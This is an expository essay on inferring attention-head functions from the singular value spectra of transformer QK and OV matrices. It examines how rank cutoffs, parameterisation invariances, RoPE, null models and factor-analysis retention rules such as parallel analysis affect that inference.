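# Choosing a rank threshold when inferring what attention heads do from their weights

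## How can a weight matrix say anything about what an attention head does?

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A small model has about a hundred heads and a large one has thousands. Training adjusts their weights without anyone specifying what each head should do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations in a network's parts produce its behaviour.

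Researchers can learn what attention heads do by running the model on many texts and watching each head. It takes less compute to examine a head's weights without running the model. The researcher multiplies the weight matrices together, splits the product into independent directions ranked by strength, discards those below some cutoff, and describes the head by the few that remain. This description depends heavily on the cutoff, and to judge the cutoff one needs to know what the matrices are and where the directions come from.

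### One head, step by step

For every token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Its width, d, is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its own result back in. The usual account of what a single head does there comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A head has a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$ and a value matrix $W_V$, each of which shrinks a vector from width d to a much smaller head dimension $d_h$, usually 64 or 128. Its output matrix $W_O$ expands the result back to width d. Write $x_t$ for the residual vector of the token that the head is updating and $x_s$ for that of a token it might read from. The head then works as follows:

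1. It computes a query $W_Q x_t$, and a key $W_K x_s$ for the current token and every earlier one.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and passes these scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights $A_{ts}$ that sum to one.
3. It computes a value $W_V x_s$ for each token and averages the values using those weights.
4. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream of token t.

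Queries and keys only ever meet in a product, and so do values and outputs, so the four matrices collapse into two:

$$\text{score}_{ts} = \frac{x_t^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_s .$$

The first product is the QK matrix, which determines where the head looks. The second is the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes once it has looked. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two questions are separable. Suppose one runs a model made only of attention layers, records all its attention weights and holds them fixed: what remains is a linear function of the input tokens. (They set aside biases and most of layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, because both largely fold into the neighbouring weights.)

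Both products are d by d, which for GPT-2 small means 589,824 entries each, but those entries can't all vary independently. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. $W_V$ reduces 768 numbers to 64 before $W_O$ is applied, so the output stays inside a 64-dimensional subspace, and at least 704 independent input directions have no effect on it. The same argument applies to the QK matrix. Both matrices therefore have rank at most $d_h$, which is why Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, work with only 64 components per head in GPT-2 small.

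Papers call QK and OV "low-rank" because of this cap, which causes some confusion. Even an untrained head with random weights is low-rank in this sense. A researcher who infers something about a trained head from its low rank must mean that the head makes real use of far fewer than $d_h$ directions.

### Singular values, energy and the best approximation

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix M into a sum of simple pieces:

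$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $u_i$. Each piece multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. For an OV matrix, $v_i$ is a direction the head reads from the residual stream and $u_i$ is the direction it writes to. Papers that multiply from the other side swap the two. The full list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

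A small case makes this concrete. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

M maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 9) and the input (1, −1) to (3, −1). The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs, which makes these the singular directions. M stretches the first input by $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$ and the second by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, which are its singular values.

The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, here 45 + 5 = 50. It always equals the sum of the squared entries (9 + 0 + 16 + 25). The first direction therefore holds 90% of the energy of M. Keeping only that direction gives

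$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries differ from those of M by a total squared error of 5, exactly the energy of the discarded direction. By a theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936, no other matrix of rank one comes closer. The general version holds for any k: among all matrices of rank k or less, the sum of the first k pieces has the smallest total squared error, $\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$. It also has the smallest worst-case error for an input of length one, which is $\sigma_{k+1}$. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, write out both forms for the QK matrix.

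The rank-one approximation $M_1$ is "best" only in a narrow sense. It keeps ninety per cent of the energy of M, yet on the input (1, −1) it gives zero, while M gives (3, −1). Energy describes the average squared output over inputs that have no preferred direction. If the actual inputs lie mostly along (1, −1), $M_1$ has kept the wrong direction.

### Four roles and one task

The roles that researchers give to heads mostly describe what a head attends to and what it writes. A previous-token head attends to the token before the current one and passes information about it forward. A duplicate-token head attends from a word to an earlier occurrence of the same word, and its output marks the repetition. A copying head makes the token it attends to more likely to be the model's next output. A name-mover head does this with people's names, where a name should come next in a sentence.

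Several of the best-studied examples come from the indirect-object-identification (IOI) task, in which a sentence introduces two people and then has one of them give something to the other. After "Mary and John were thirsty, so John handed a glass of water to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". One way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, and they attributed most of this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

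GPT-2 small is less reliable on IOI than the 99.3% figure suggests. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gives the right name as its answer about 80% of the time. But the circuit is known in enough detail that IOI heads have become a standard test for new methods.

Some of the evidence for these roles comes from weights. To check that name-mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual vector of a name after the model's first layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into scores over the vocabulary. For all three name movers, the original name scored in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues instead. A positive eigenvalue of the token-to-token version of the OV matrix corresponds, roughly, to a group of tokens that raise their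 own probability. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, though they warn that a matrix with all positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens it reads.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that weights can reveal what a head does. Elhelo and Geva turned each OV matrix into a table of scores from every token to every other, then checked how often the table matched a given relation, for instance by scoring "Paris" near the top for "France". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between these scores and what the heads produced when the model ran was 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. Silencing the heads identified for capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while silencing random heads left it at 95%. The correlation was weaker for some relations,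 such as "word to last letter", where it was 0.67 and fell to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. What a head does can therefore depend on context that its OV matrix does not contain.

So a weight matrix can carry information about what an attention head does. All three of these tests, however, used the whole matrix, without discarding directions below a cutoff.

### From a few large singular values to a named job

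The inference that needs examining goes further, and it has four steps:

1. A few singular values stand out from the rest.
2. So the matrix is effectively low-rank.
3. So the head does something simple.
4. So the top singular directions name what it does.

People seldom write the chain out in full, but some come close. A practitioners' guide, *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, says that a head performing one interpretable operation, such as copying the previous token, "will have a rapidly decaying spectrum". It treats a high ratio of the first singular value to the second as the mark of a single dominant operation, but adds that causal tests must settle whether the head is necessary. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They infer directly from the Eckart–Young theorem that the top singular vectors give a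 head's dominant directions, "effectively defining its primary functional roles". In one striking example, all five of a head's top singular-vector pairs concern colours. But the theorem is about reconstructing a matrix, not about the roles of heads, and Gentile and colleagues themselves note that a direction's real contribution also depends on the input and the attention scores.

The number of directions to keep usually comes from convention. An energy rule keeps the smallest k for which

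$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge 0.9,$$

or some other round figure: Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, reports 80, 90, 95 and 99% side by side. A top-k rule fixes the number in advance. Gentile and colleagues describe heads by their top five directions, and Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, interpret the top three in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. A ratio rule looks for $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, or $\sigma_1/\sigma_k$, above some value. The practitioners' guide gives no figure for what counts as high.

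These conventions can give very different results. Suppose a head has 64 singular values, the first equal to 8 and the other 63 all equal to 1. The ratio rule finds one dominant direction, and the top-five rule keeps five. The 90% rule keeps 52, because the 63 small values together hold almost half the energy. A small change in the cutoff can also change the result. In the two-by-two example above, a 90% cutoff keeps one direction and a 91% cutoff keeps both. Someone still has to decide whether the resulting number is low. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) applies a 90% cutoff to the query and key vectors that a Qwen model produces on real text, gets 50 to 60 directions out of 128, and concludes that the vectors are highly compressible, though another reader might object that this is nearly half of the directions.

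Each step of the chain needs its own support. Even a matrix of random numbers has a largest singular value, so showing that a singular value stands out requires comparing it with a null model, a random matrix that represents a head that has learned nothing.

Calling a weight matrix effectively low rank implies that some of its directions can be safely discarded, but the weights alone may not be enough to determine which ones. A direction adds to the attention score the product of its singular value, the query token's component along $u_i$ and the key token's component along $v_i$. Sanyal and colleagues point out that if every token has nearly the same component along some direction, that direction adds nearly the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it, however large the singular value. (In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, a bias that depends on distance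 can remain.) Conversely, a direction with a small singular value can matter if text varies a great deal along it.

The link between low rank and simplicity is even weaker. The identity matrix does something very simple, copying its input exactly, yet all its singular values are equal. A head that exactly copied anything within a 64-dimensional subspace would also have a flat spectrum, so it would look complicated by every rule above. Conversely, a head with only a few strong directions can do several jobs. Cho and colleagues found a head whose second query–key direction links "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting that singular value to zero disrupted the pattern. The same head has other directions that they describe as "position localization". *Beyond Components* (2025) also reports several independent operations in a single IOI head.

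Researchers already infer what a head does from its top directions. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) converts the singular vectors of OV matrices into tokens to investigate what particular heads do. Some evidence suggests this can work. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) cites several studies in which the features a head uses tend to line up with its singular vectors, but adds that the alignment needs further exploration. The alignment cannot hold everywhere, because singular vectors must be perpendicular and the features a model uses need not be. In any case, a plausible label is weak evidence that a direction is meaningful. Cho and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of their singular vectors, and many scored well at predicting which texts would activate the direction. They do not treat those scores as proof that the directions mean anything,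 because earlier work had shown that the same procedure produces plausible explanations for random features.

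## Which matrix should be measured, and against what kind of randomness?

Setting a threshold requires choosing a matrix to decompose and a random matrix to compare it with. Published work differs on both. Some researchers decompose $W_Q$ or $W_K$, some decompose their product, and some decompose the query weights of every head in a layer together. A head can look low-rank under one of these choices and not under another.

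### The query matrix alone

Take any invertible $d_h$-by-$d_h$ matrix A. Replace $W_Q$ with $A W_Q$, and $W_K$ with $A^{-\top} W_K$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of A. The QK matrix becomes

$$(A W_Q)^\top (A^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Changing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in a way that preserves their product leaves every attention score the same, which *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states as a lemma. Similarly, replacing $W_V$ with $B W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O B^{-1}$ leaves the OV matrix the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) therefore treats the two products, not the four matrices, as the fixed objects of a head.

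The spectra of the separate matrices do change. Suppose a toy head with $d = d_h = 2$ has as its QK matrix the two-by-two M used above, with singular values $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt{5}$. Here are three ways to build it, with the share of energy that the strongest direction holds in each matrix:

| How the head splits M | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | QK matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ is the identity, $W_K = M$ | 50% | 90% | 90% |
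| $W_Q = M^\top$, $W_K$ is the identity | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Each side takes the square root of every singular value | 75% | 75% | 90% |

A 90% rule on $W_Q$ can keep one direction or two for heads that behave identically. More generally, if the QK matrix is $U \Sigma V^\top$, with the nonzero singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, then $W_Q = D U^\top$ and $W_K = D^{-1} \Sigma V^\top$ give the same head for any positive diagonal matrix $D$. The singular values of $W_Q$ are the diagonal entries of $D$, so they can be any positive numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) calls a quantity of this kind "a property of the parameterization rather than of the model".

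One might object that training returns one particular $W_Q$, not the whole family. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours the matrices in the last row, with a total energy of about 18, over those in the first two rows, with a total energy of 52. If training fully reached this lowest-energy form, the singular values of $W_Q$ would be the square roots of the QK matrix's singular values and would carry real information. But I know of no reason to expect real training runs to get all the way there, and the 90% rule would still give two directions for $W_Q$ and one for the product. Yao and colleagues accept the objection in part. They hold that the geometry of one set of weights is a fact about that set, and that a researcher who wants to claim more must show that it holds across random seeds and training runs.

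The product's spectrum is also cheap to compute. Factor $W_Q^\top = Q_1 R_1$ and $W_K^\top = Q_2 R_2$, where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are only $d_h$ by $d_h$. Then

$$W_Q^\top W_K = Q_1 \,(R_1 R_2^\top)\, Q_2^\top .$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ preserve lengths, so the singular values of the small matrix $R_1 R_2^\top$ are exactly the $d_h$ singular values of the full matrix that can be nonzero under the rank cap. For GPT-2 small, this means decomposing a 64-by-64 matrix instead of a 768-by-768 one. It also avoids computing the other 704 singular values, which are zero but tend to come out as tiny nonzero numbers in computer arithmetic. Multiplying the small matrix's singular vectors by $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ recovers the directions in the residual stream. The same method works for the OV matrix.

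The spectrum of the QK matrix misses part of the attention score in models, such as BERT, that add a constant vector (a bias) to each query and key. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, expand the score in these models into four terms. Two are equal for every token the head might read, so the softmax cancels them. The other two are the QK term and $b_Q^\top W_K x_s$, where $b_Q$ is the query bias. The spectrum omits this last term, which raises the scores of certain tokens whatever the current token is.

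### One head or a whole layer

Model files usually store the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one stacked matrix, and many spectral studies decompose that matrix. Its large size suits random-matrix theory, but its singular directions can combine contributions from several heads. If all 12 heads in a layer read the same direction with strength 1, the stacked matrix stretches that direction by $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, so the direction may stand out in the stack even if it is unremarkable in every head.

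In BERT-base, Cordonnier and colleagues found that the QK matrices of single heads were not low-rank on average, but that a third of the dimensions captured almost all the energy in the product of the stacked query and key matrices. That product is the sum of the heads' QK matrices, so two heads with opposite QK matrices would cancel out. The model never applies this sum, because each head has its own softmax. The result supports their conclusion that heads share directions, but it isn't evidence that any single head is simple.

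Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared stacked matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the predictions of random-matrix theory. In the Pythia and Llama blocks they examined most closely, the query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the random range, while those of the output matrices stayed within it. They infer that the output matrices learned less. This is a reasonable description of where training changed the weights but a weaker claim about function, because multiplying each head's $W_V$ by a suitable invertible matrix B, and its $W_O$ by the inverse, would move structure from $W_V$ into $W_O$ without changing what the model computes.

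### Normalisation weights

Layer normalisation also multiplies every coordinate of the residual vector by a learned gain. A researcher can leave the gains separate or fold them into the weights, which turns the QK matrix into

$$\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\; W_Q^\top W_K\; \mathrm{diag}(\gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ is the list of gains. The model is the same either way, but the spectrum is not. If the QK matrix is the two-by-two identity and the gains are 1 and 3, folding gives singular values of 1 and 9, and the top direction's share of the energy jumps from 50% to 99%.

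Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, report a related problem with the composition score, a standard measure of how strongly one head's output feeds another. The score changed substantially when they simplified the weights in ways that don't affect the model's behaviour. The folded matrix is the better choice here because it is the whole map from normalised residual vectors to attention scores. Researchers who report a rank should at least state which version of the matrix they used.

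### Rotary embeddings and shared keys

GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, but many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Only the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens survives in the score, so the head has a family of QK matrices:

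$$\mathrm{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K ,$$

where $R(\Delta)$ is the combined rotation.

The spectrum can change a great deal with distance. For a head with one rotary pair and $W_Q = W_K = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, the singular values at distance zero are 9 and 1, so one direction holds 99% of the energy. Where the rotation reaches a quarter turn, both singular values are 3. Under an energy rule, this head would count as rank one at the first distance and full rank at the second.

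Sanyal and colleagues decompose the distance-zero matrix and describe it as a proxy. They correctly point out that the rotation acts inside the head, so it can't raise the rank above $d_h$ or make the head read a new part of the residual stream. But those limits don't determine how the energy is divided among the directions. Distance zero is also an odd choice, because it describes a token attending to itself. A previous-token head, for example, attends at distance one.

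How much this matters varies by head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures it with a ratio $\rho$, the energy of $\mathrm{QK}(\Delta) - \mathrm{QK}(0)$ divided by the energy of $\mathrm{QK}(0)$, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the model's context length. The energy of that difference also limits how far the singular values can move, so a head with $\rho$ near zero has nearly the same spectrum at most of these distances. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, low $\rho$ was associated with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). The distance-zero spectrum may therefore be a fair summary for induction heads, though their $\rho$ could be low relative to other heads without being near zero.

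RoPE also restricts A, which must now commute with every rotation, so A can only rotate and rescale within each pair. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $d_h$ free numbers per head instead of $d_h^2$, or 128 instead of 16,384 for a head dimension of 128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that, apart from reordering the heads, no further freedom exists on the query–key side. Thresholds on $W_Q$ are still unreliable because, as Yao and colleagues note, each pair can have its own scale, which is enough to change the spectrum. The value–output side keeps its full freedom because RoPE doesn't act on it.

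In many of the same models, several query heads also share one key head and one value head. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so each group contains four query heads. Each query head still has its own QK matrix, but all four in a group draw their key directions from the same 128-dimensional subspace. Finding similar top key directions in all four is therefore weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, and a null model for the group should also use a shared key matrix.

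Sharing also distorts comparisons between stacked matrices because it reduces the number of singular values they have. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted singular values above a noise edge in 11 models. The value matrices averaged 1,392 per layer in LLaMA-2-7B, which doesn't share heads, and 219 in LLaMA-3-8B, which does. The researchers interpreted the drop as a sign that shared value heads spread learned structure over many directions. But the value matrix has 4,096 singular values in LLaMA-2-7B and only 1,024 in LLaMA-3-8B, so the proportion above the edge falls less sharply, from 34% to 21%. For keys, the count falls from 1,517 to 341, but the proportion falls only from 37% to 33%.

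### What counts as random

A null model keeps some features of the trained weights and randomises the rest. A comparison with it can count only the randomised features as learned.

| Null model | What it keeps | What counts as learned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian entries | The matrix's shape and typical entry size | Any dependence between entries, including the rank cap of a QK matrix |
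| Product of two Gaussian matrices | d, $d_h$ and the overall scale | Uneven strengths within either factor, and alignment between the two |
| Shuffled entries | The exact set of weights | How the weights are arranged, but not how large they are |
| The model's initial weights | The random draw that training started from | Every later change, including shrinkage from weight decay |
| Random subspaces | The number of dimensions a head reads or writes | Overlap with the subspaces of other heads |

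The standard random baseline is a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. When such a matrix is large, its squared singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a fixed curve with a sharp upper limit. This baseline is sensible for $W_Q$ alone but poor for a QK matrix. In a 768-by-768 Gaussian matrix, the largest squared singular value is about four times the average over all 768 directions. An untrained GPT-2 head's QK matrix with the same sum of squared singular values has only 64 directions, so its average over those directions is twelve times the Gaussian average, or about three times the Gaussian maximum. Nearly all 64 directions would therefore count as outliers before the head had learned anything.

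The problem comes from the dependence between entries. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post on the same models, finds that the entries of a random QK product are almost exactly Gaussian when taken one at a time. The dependence affects singular values, but it makes no difference to some other statistics. For example, *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) measures how much of a QK matrix's energy is symmetric, meaning unaffected by swapping the query and key tokens. The expected share is close to half for both independent entries and a Gaussian product, whatever the head dimension.

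Shuffling avoids the Gaussian assumption, but a few very large learned weights can raise the null's own edge and hide real structure, because a single weight of size w forces a singular value of at least w wherever it lands. In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffled the weights of a small image classifier at several points in training. After shuffling, one layer showed no outliers when test accuracy was at its best, and nine after prolonged training had ruined it. For a head, one should shuffle $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately and then multiply them, because shuffling the QK matrix itself destroys the rank cap.

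The most literal baseline for "nothing learned" is the model's initial weights. *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024) tracks a key matrix in a tiny GPT from its Marchenko–Pastur starting point through 5,000 training steps. Most models are released without their initial weights, although the Pythia models include them. Comparing a head with its initial weights can also mislead about its function, because the head might hardly change while other layers learn to write along directions it already happened to read.

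Yamagiwa and colleagues discard the singular values and compare the subspaces that pairs of heads read and write. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream have an expected overlap of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, on a scale where identical subspaces score 64. The measure doesn't depend on A, but it can't be used to determine how many of a head's directions to keep.

For a single head's QK matrix, the product of two Gaussian matrices is the most natural starting point. Angerami (2026), in *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, simulated this product at GPT-2 small's dimensions. The simulated spectrum resembled the Marchenko–Pastur curve but was wider, and its largest values exceeded the single-matrix limit by a modest amount that was still enough to matter for borderline directions. Some trained heads stayed close to the simulated baseline, while others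 had a few values far above it. The largest trained values appeared in the earliest layers.

Angerami marks the post as a work in progress, and two inconsistencies limit its usefulness. Angerami compares a noise-like head with one that has clear outliers, but the caption and the main text contradict each other about which is which. Angerami also defines the "eigenvalues" as squared singular values, then equates the sum of their squares with the matrix's energy, which is true only of the singular values themselves. The reported ratio of largest to smallest value is about 4 for most GPT-2 heads. In a random product of this size, the ratio is roughly 5 for squared singular values and a little over 2 for singular values. A typical head's spectrum is therefore slightly flatter than noise if the post plots squared singular values, but clearly less flat if it plots singular values.

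The product null also needs a scale, and matching the entry sizes of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ makes that scale depend on the arbitrary choice of A. Suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the two-by-two identity. Gaussian factors with matching entry sizes give a product with an expected energy of 2, the same as the real QK matrix. Applying A = diag(10, 1) leaves the QK matrix unchanged, but it raises the matched null's expected energy to 51 and makes its typical singular values five times larger. Setting the scale from the QK matrix's own energy avoids this, but counts any learned outliers as noise. A scale based on the median singular value is less sensitive to a few large ones, but it assumes that most of the head's directions are noise.

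## How do the retention rules of factor analysis choose a number of components?

Comparing a head with a null model gives two lists of singular values, and a researcher still needs a rule for deciding how many directions to keep. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman tried to infer students' underlying skills from their test scores. In the standard factor model, which Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, sets out in these terms, student i's score on test j is

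$$x_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \eta_{ik}\,\lambda_{jk} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\eta_{ik}$ is the student's level on skill k, $\lambda_{jk}$ is how much the test draws on that skill, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that student on that test. The researcher sees only the scores and does not know r, the number of skills (or "common factors").

Researchers usually start by rescaling every test to a variance of one and computing the correlations between tests. The eigenvalues of this correlation matrix are the squared singular values of the rescaled score table, divided by the number of students. They add up to the number of tests, p. If the tests had nothing in common and the sample were infinite, every eigenvalue would be exactly one. Shared skills push some eigenvalues up and the rest down. For example, two tests with a correlation of 0.6 have eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. Chance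 correlations in a finite sample have the same effect, so researchers have to distinguish shared skills from chance.

### Six rules

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one. A smaller component accounts for less variance than a single variable does, so it hardly seems worth keeping. The threshold comes from Guttman, who used the number of eigenvalues above one as a lower bound on the number of factors. But that bound applies to the whole population, and samples behave differently. According to a talk at the Psychometric Society (2016), about half of the sample eigenvalues will exceed one even if the variables are completely unrelated, because the eigenvalues must average one.

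In Cattell's scree test, the researcher plots the eigenvalues in descending order, looks for the "elbow" where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope, and keeps the components before it. People disagree about where the elbow is, so some software picks the point where the slope changes most abruptly.

The energy rule from the first section keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. This controls how well the retained components reconstruct the data, but noise has variance too, so the number of components kept has no particular connection to the number of factors. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* compares rules on six gene-expression data sets and calls this one "completely arbitrary".

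Bartlett's test asks whether the eigenvalues that remain, after setting aside the first k, could all be equal in the population. If the test rejects equality, the researcher sets aside one more and tests again. The test statistic is roughly

$$n \,q\, \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the remaining eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the remaining eigenvalues}}\right),$$

where n is the number of observations and q the number of remaining eigenvalues. Because of the factor n, a large enough sample makes any inequality significant. Two variables with a correlation of 0.1 have eigenvalues of 1.1 and 0.9, which gives a statistic of about 1 for 100 observations and 10 for 1,000. The 5% cutoff is about 4. On all six gene-expression data sets, Bartlett's test discarded nothing.

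The minimum average partial rule comes from Velicer (1976), in *Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations*. The researcher removes the first m components from the data and computes the correlations $a_{vw}$ that remain between the J variables, then averages their squares:

$$f_m = \frac{1}{J(J-1)}\sum_{v \ne w} a_{vw}^2 .$$

This average falls as long as the removed components are shared by several variables. After that, each further component mostly removes variance that belongs to a single variable, and the average starts to rise. Velicer's rule keeps the number of components at which the average is lowest.

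Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, replaces the fixed cutoff with cutoffs computed from random data. The researcher generates many random data sets with the same numbers of people and variables as the real one, and computes the eigenvalues of each. If the largest real eigenvalue exceeds the average largest random one (or its 95th percentile, in stricter versions), the researcher keeps the first component. The researcher then compares the second real eigenvalue with the second random ones, and so on until a real eigenvalue falls below its cutoff. In Horn's own example, with 65 variables and 297 people, Kaiser's rule kept 16 components and parallel analysis kept 9. Kaiser's rule kept more because its cutoff is 1, while the largest eigenvalue of 65 unrelated variables is around 2.1 with that many people.

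Buja and Eyuboglu later used shuffled data instead of random numbers. They shuffled each column separately, so each test kept the same scores but the scores no longer matched the students.

### How often the rules are right

Researchers can check a rule by simulating data with a known number of factors. In the best-known such study, from 1986, Zwick and Velicer drew 480 sample correlation matrices from 48 populations and tried all of these rules except the fixed share. Parallel analysis and Velicer's rule did best. The scree test was usually accurate but variable, Bartlett's test was less accurate and more variable, and Kaiser's rule severely overestimated the number of components. Dobriban and Owen (2017) note in *Deterministic parallel analysis* that about 65% of parallel analysis's errors in that study were overestimates.

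Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021) ran a more demanding test in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*. Their data had 20 variables, three major factors, and 200 minor factors representing the small influences that real data contain and researchers usually ignore. They varied the sample size (100 or 1,000), the correlation between the major factors (0 or 0.5), and how much of each variable's variance the major factors explained (20–40% or 60–80%), with 1,000 samples for each of the eight combinations. The figures below are for continuous data and come from regressions they fitted to the results.

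| Rule | Right, strong major factors | Right, weak major factors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 8–12% | 0% | 0.6 to 3.7 too many |
| Scree (automated) | 2–85% | 0–23% | 0.1 to 2.0 too few |
| Parallel analysis (95th percentile) | 92–98% | 3–11% | 0.4 too few to 2.7 too many |
| Minimum average partial | 10–34% | 3–13% | 0.3 too few to 2.3 too many |

At its worst, Kaiser's rule retained more than twice the true number of components. The automated scree test was accurate only when the major factors were strong and uncorrelated. Correlated factors produce one large eigenvalue and several smaller ones, and the test put the elbow right after the large one.

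Parallel analysis did poorly with weak factors, and a larger sample made its overestimates worse. With uncorrelated major factors, the average error grew from 2.1 factors too many at 100 observations to 2.7 at 1,000. I think this is probably because the minor factors produce real correlations, which are easier to distinguish from noise with more data. Even when parallel analysis correctly shows that a component isn't noise, the component may not be one the researcher cares about.

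Another weakness is that the random data contain no factors. That is the right comparison for the first eigenvalue, but once researchers have accepted one factor, they should compare the second eigenvalue with data that contain one factor. Several newer methods do this. Caron (2026) describes the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test, which simulates data containing the factors already accepted and is equivalent to parallel analysis when there are none. In the comparison-data method, the researcher simulates data with one factor, then two, and stops when another factor no longer improves the match to the real eigenvalues. Goretzko and Ruscio (2023), in *The comparison data forest*, tested this method under 372 conditions, and it found the right number of factors in up to 85% of cases. A version that adds machine learning reached 86%. The two methods agreed 82% of the time, and they were right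 in 97% of the cases where they agreed.

### Why shuffling works, and what it hides

Parallel analysis had no mathematical justification for half a century. Dobriban provided one by writing the data as a low-rank signal plus noise, $X = S + N$. Shuffling acts on the two parts separately:

$$X_\pi = S_\pi + N_\pi .$$

If the entries within each noise column are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, then $N_\pi$ is statistically the same as N. The signal does change. It keeps all its entries, and therefore its energy, but the shuffle destroys the pattern that concentrated this energy in a few directions. For a signal with one direction of strength $\theta$, in a table of n rows and p columns, the largest singular value falls from $\theta$ to roughly

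$$\theta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\right).$$

Shuffling a 500 by 300 table reduces a factor to about a tenth of its original strength. When the remainder is small enough to ignore, the largest singular value of the shuffled data estimates that of the noise. Dobriban proved that, for large tables, parallel analysis then keeps every factor clearly above the noise and none clearly below it.

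The proof assumes that each factor affects more than a few variables. If a factor affects only one variable, shuffling that variable's column only reorders the same numbers, so the factor stays at full strength in the shuffled data and is counted as noise. This condition may not be very demanding in practice, since six variables out of 300 were enough in Dobriban's simulations.

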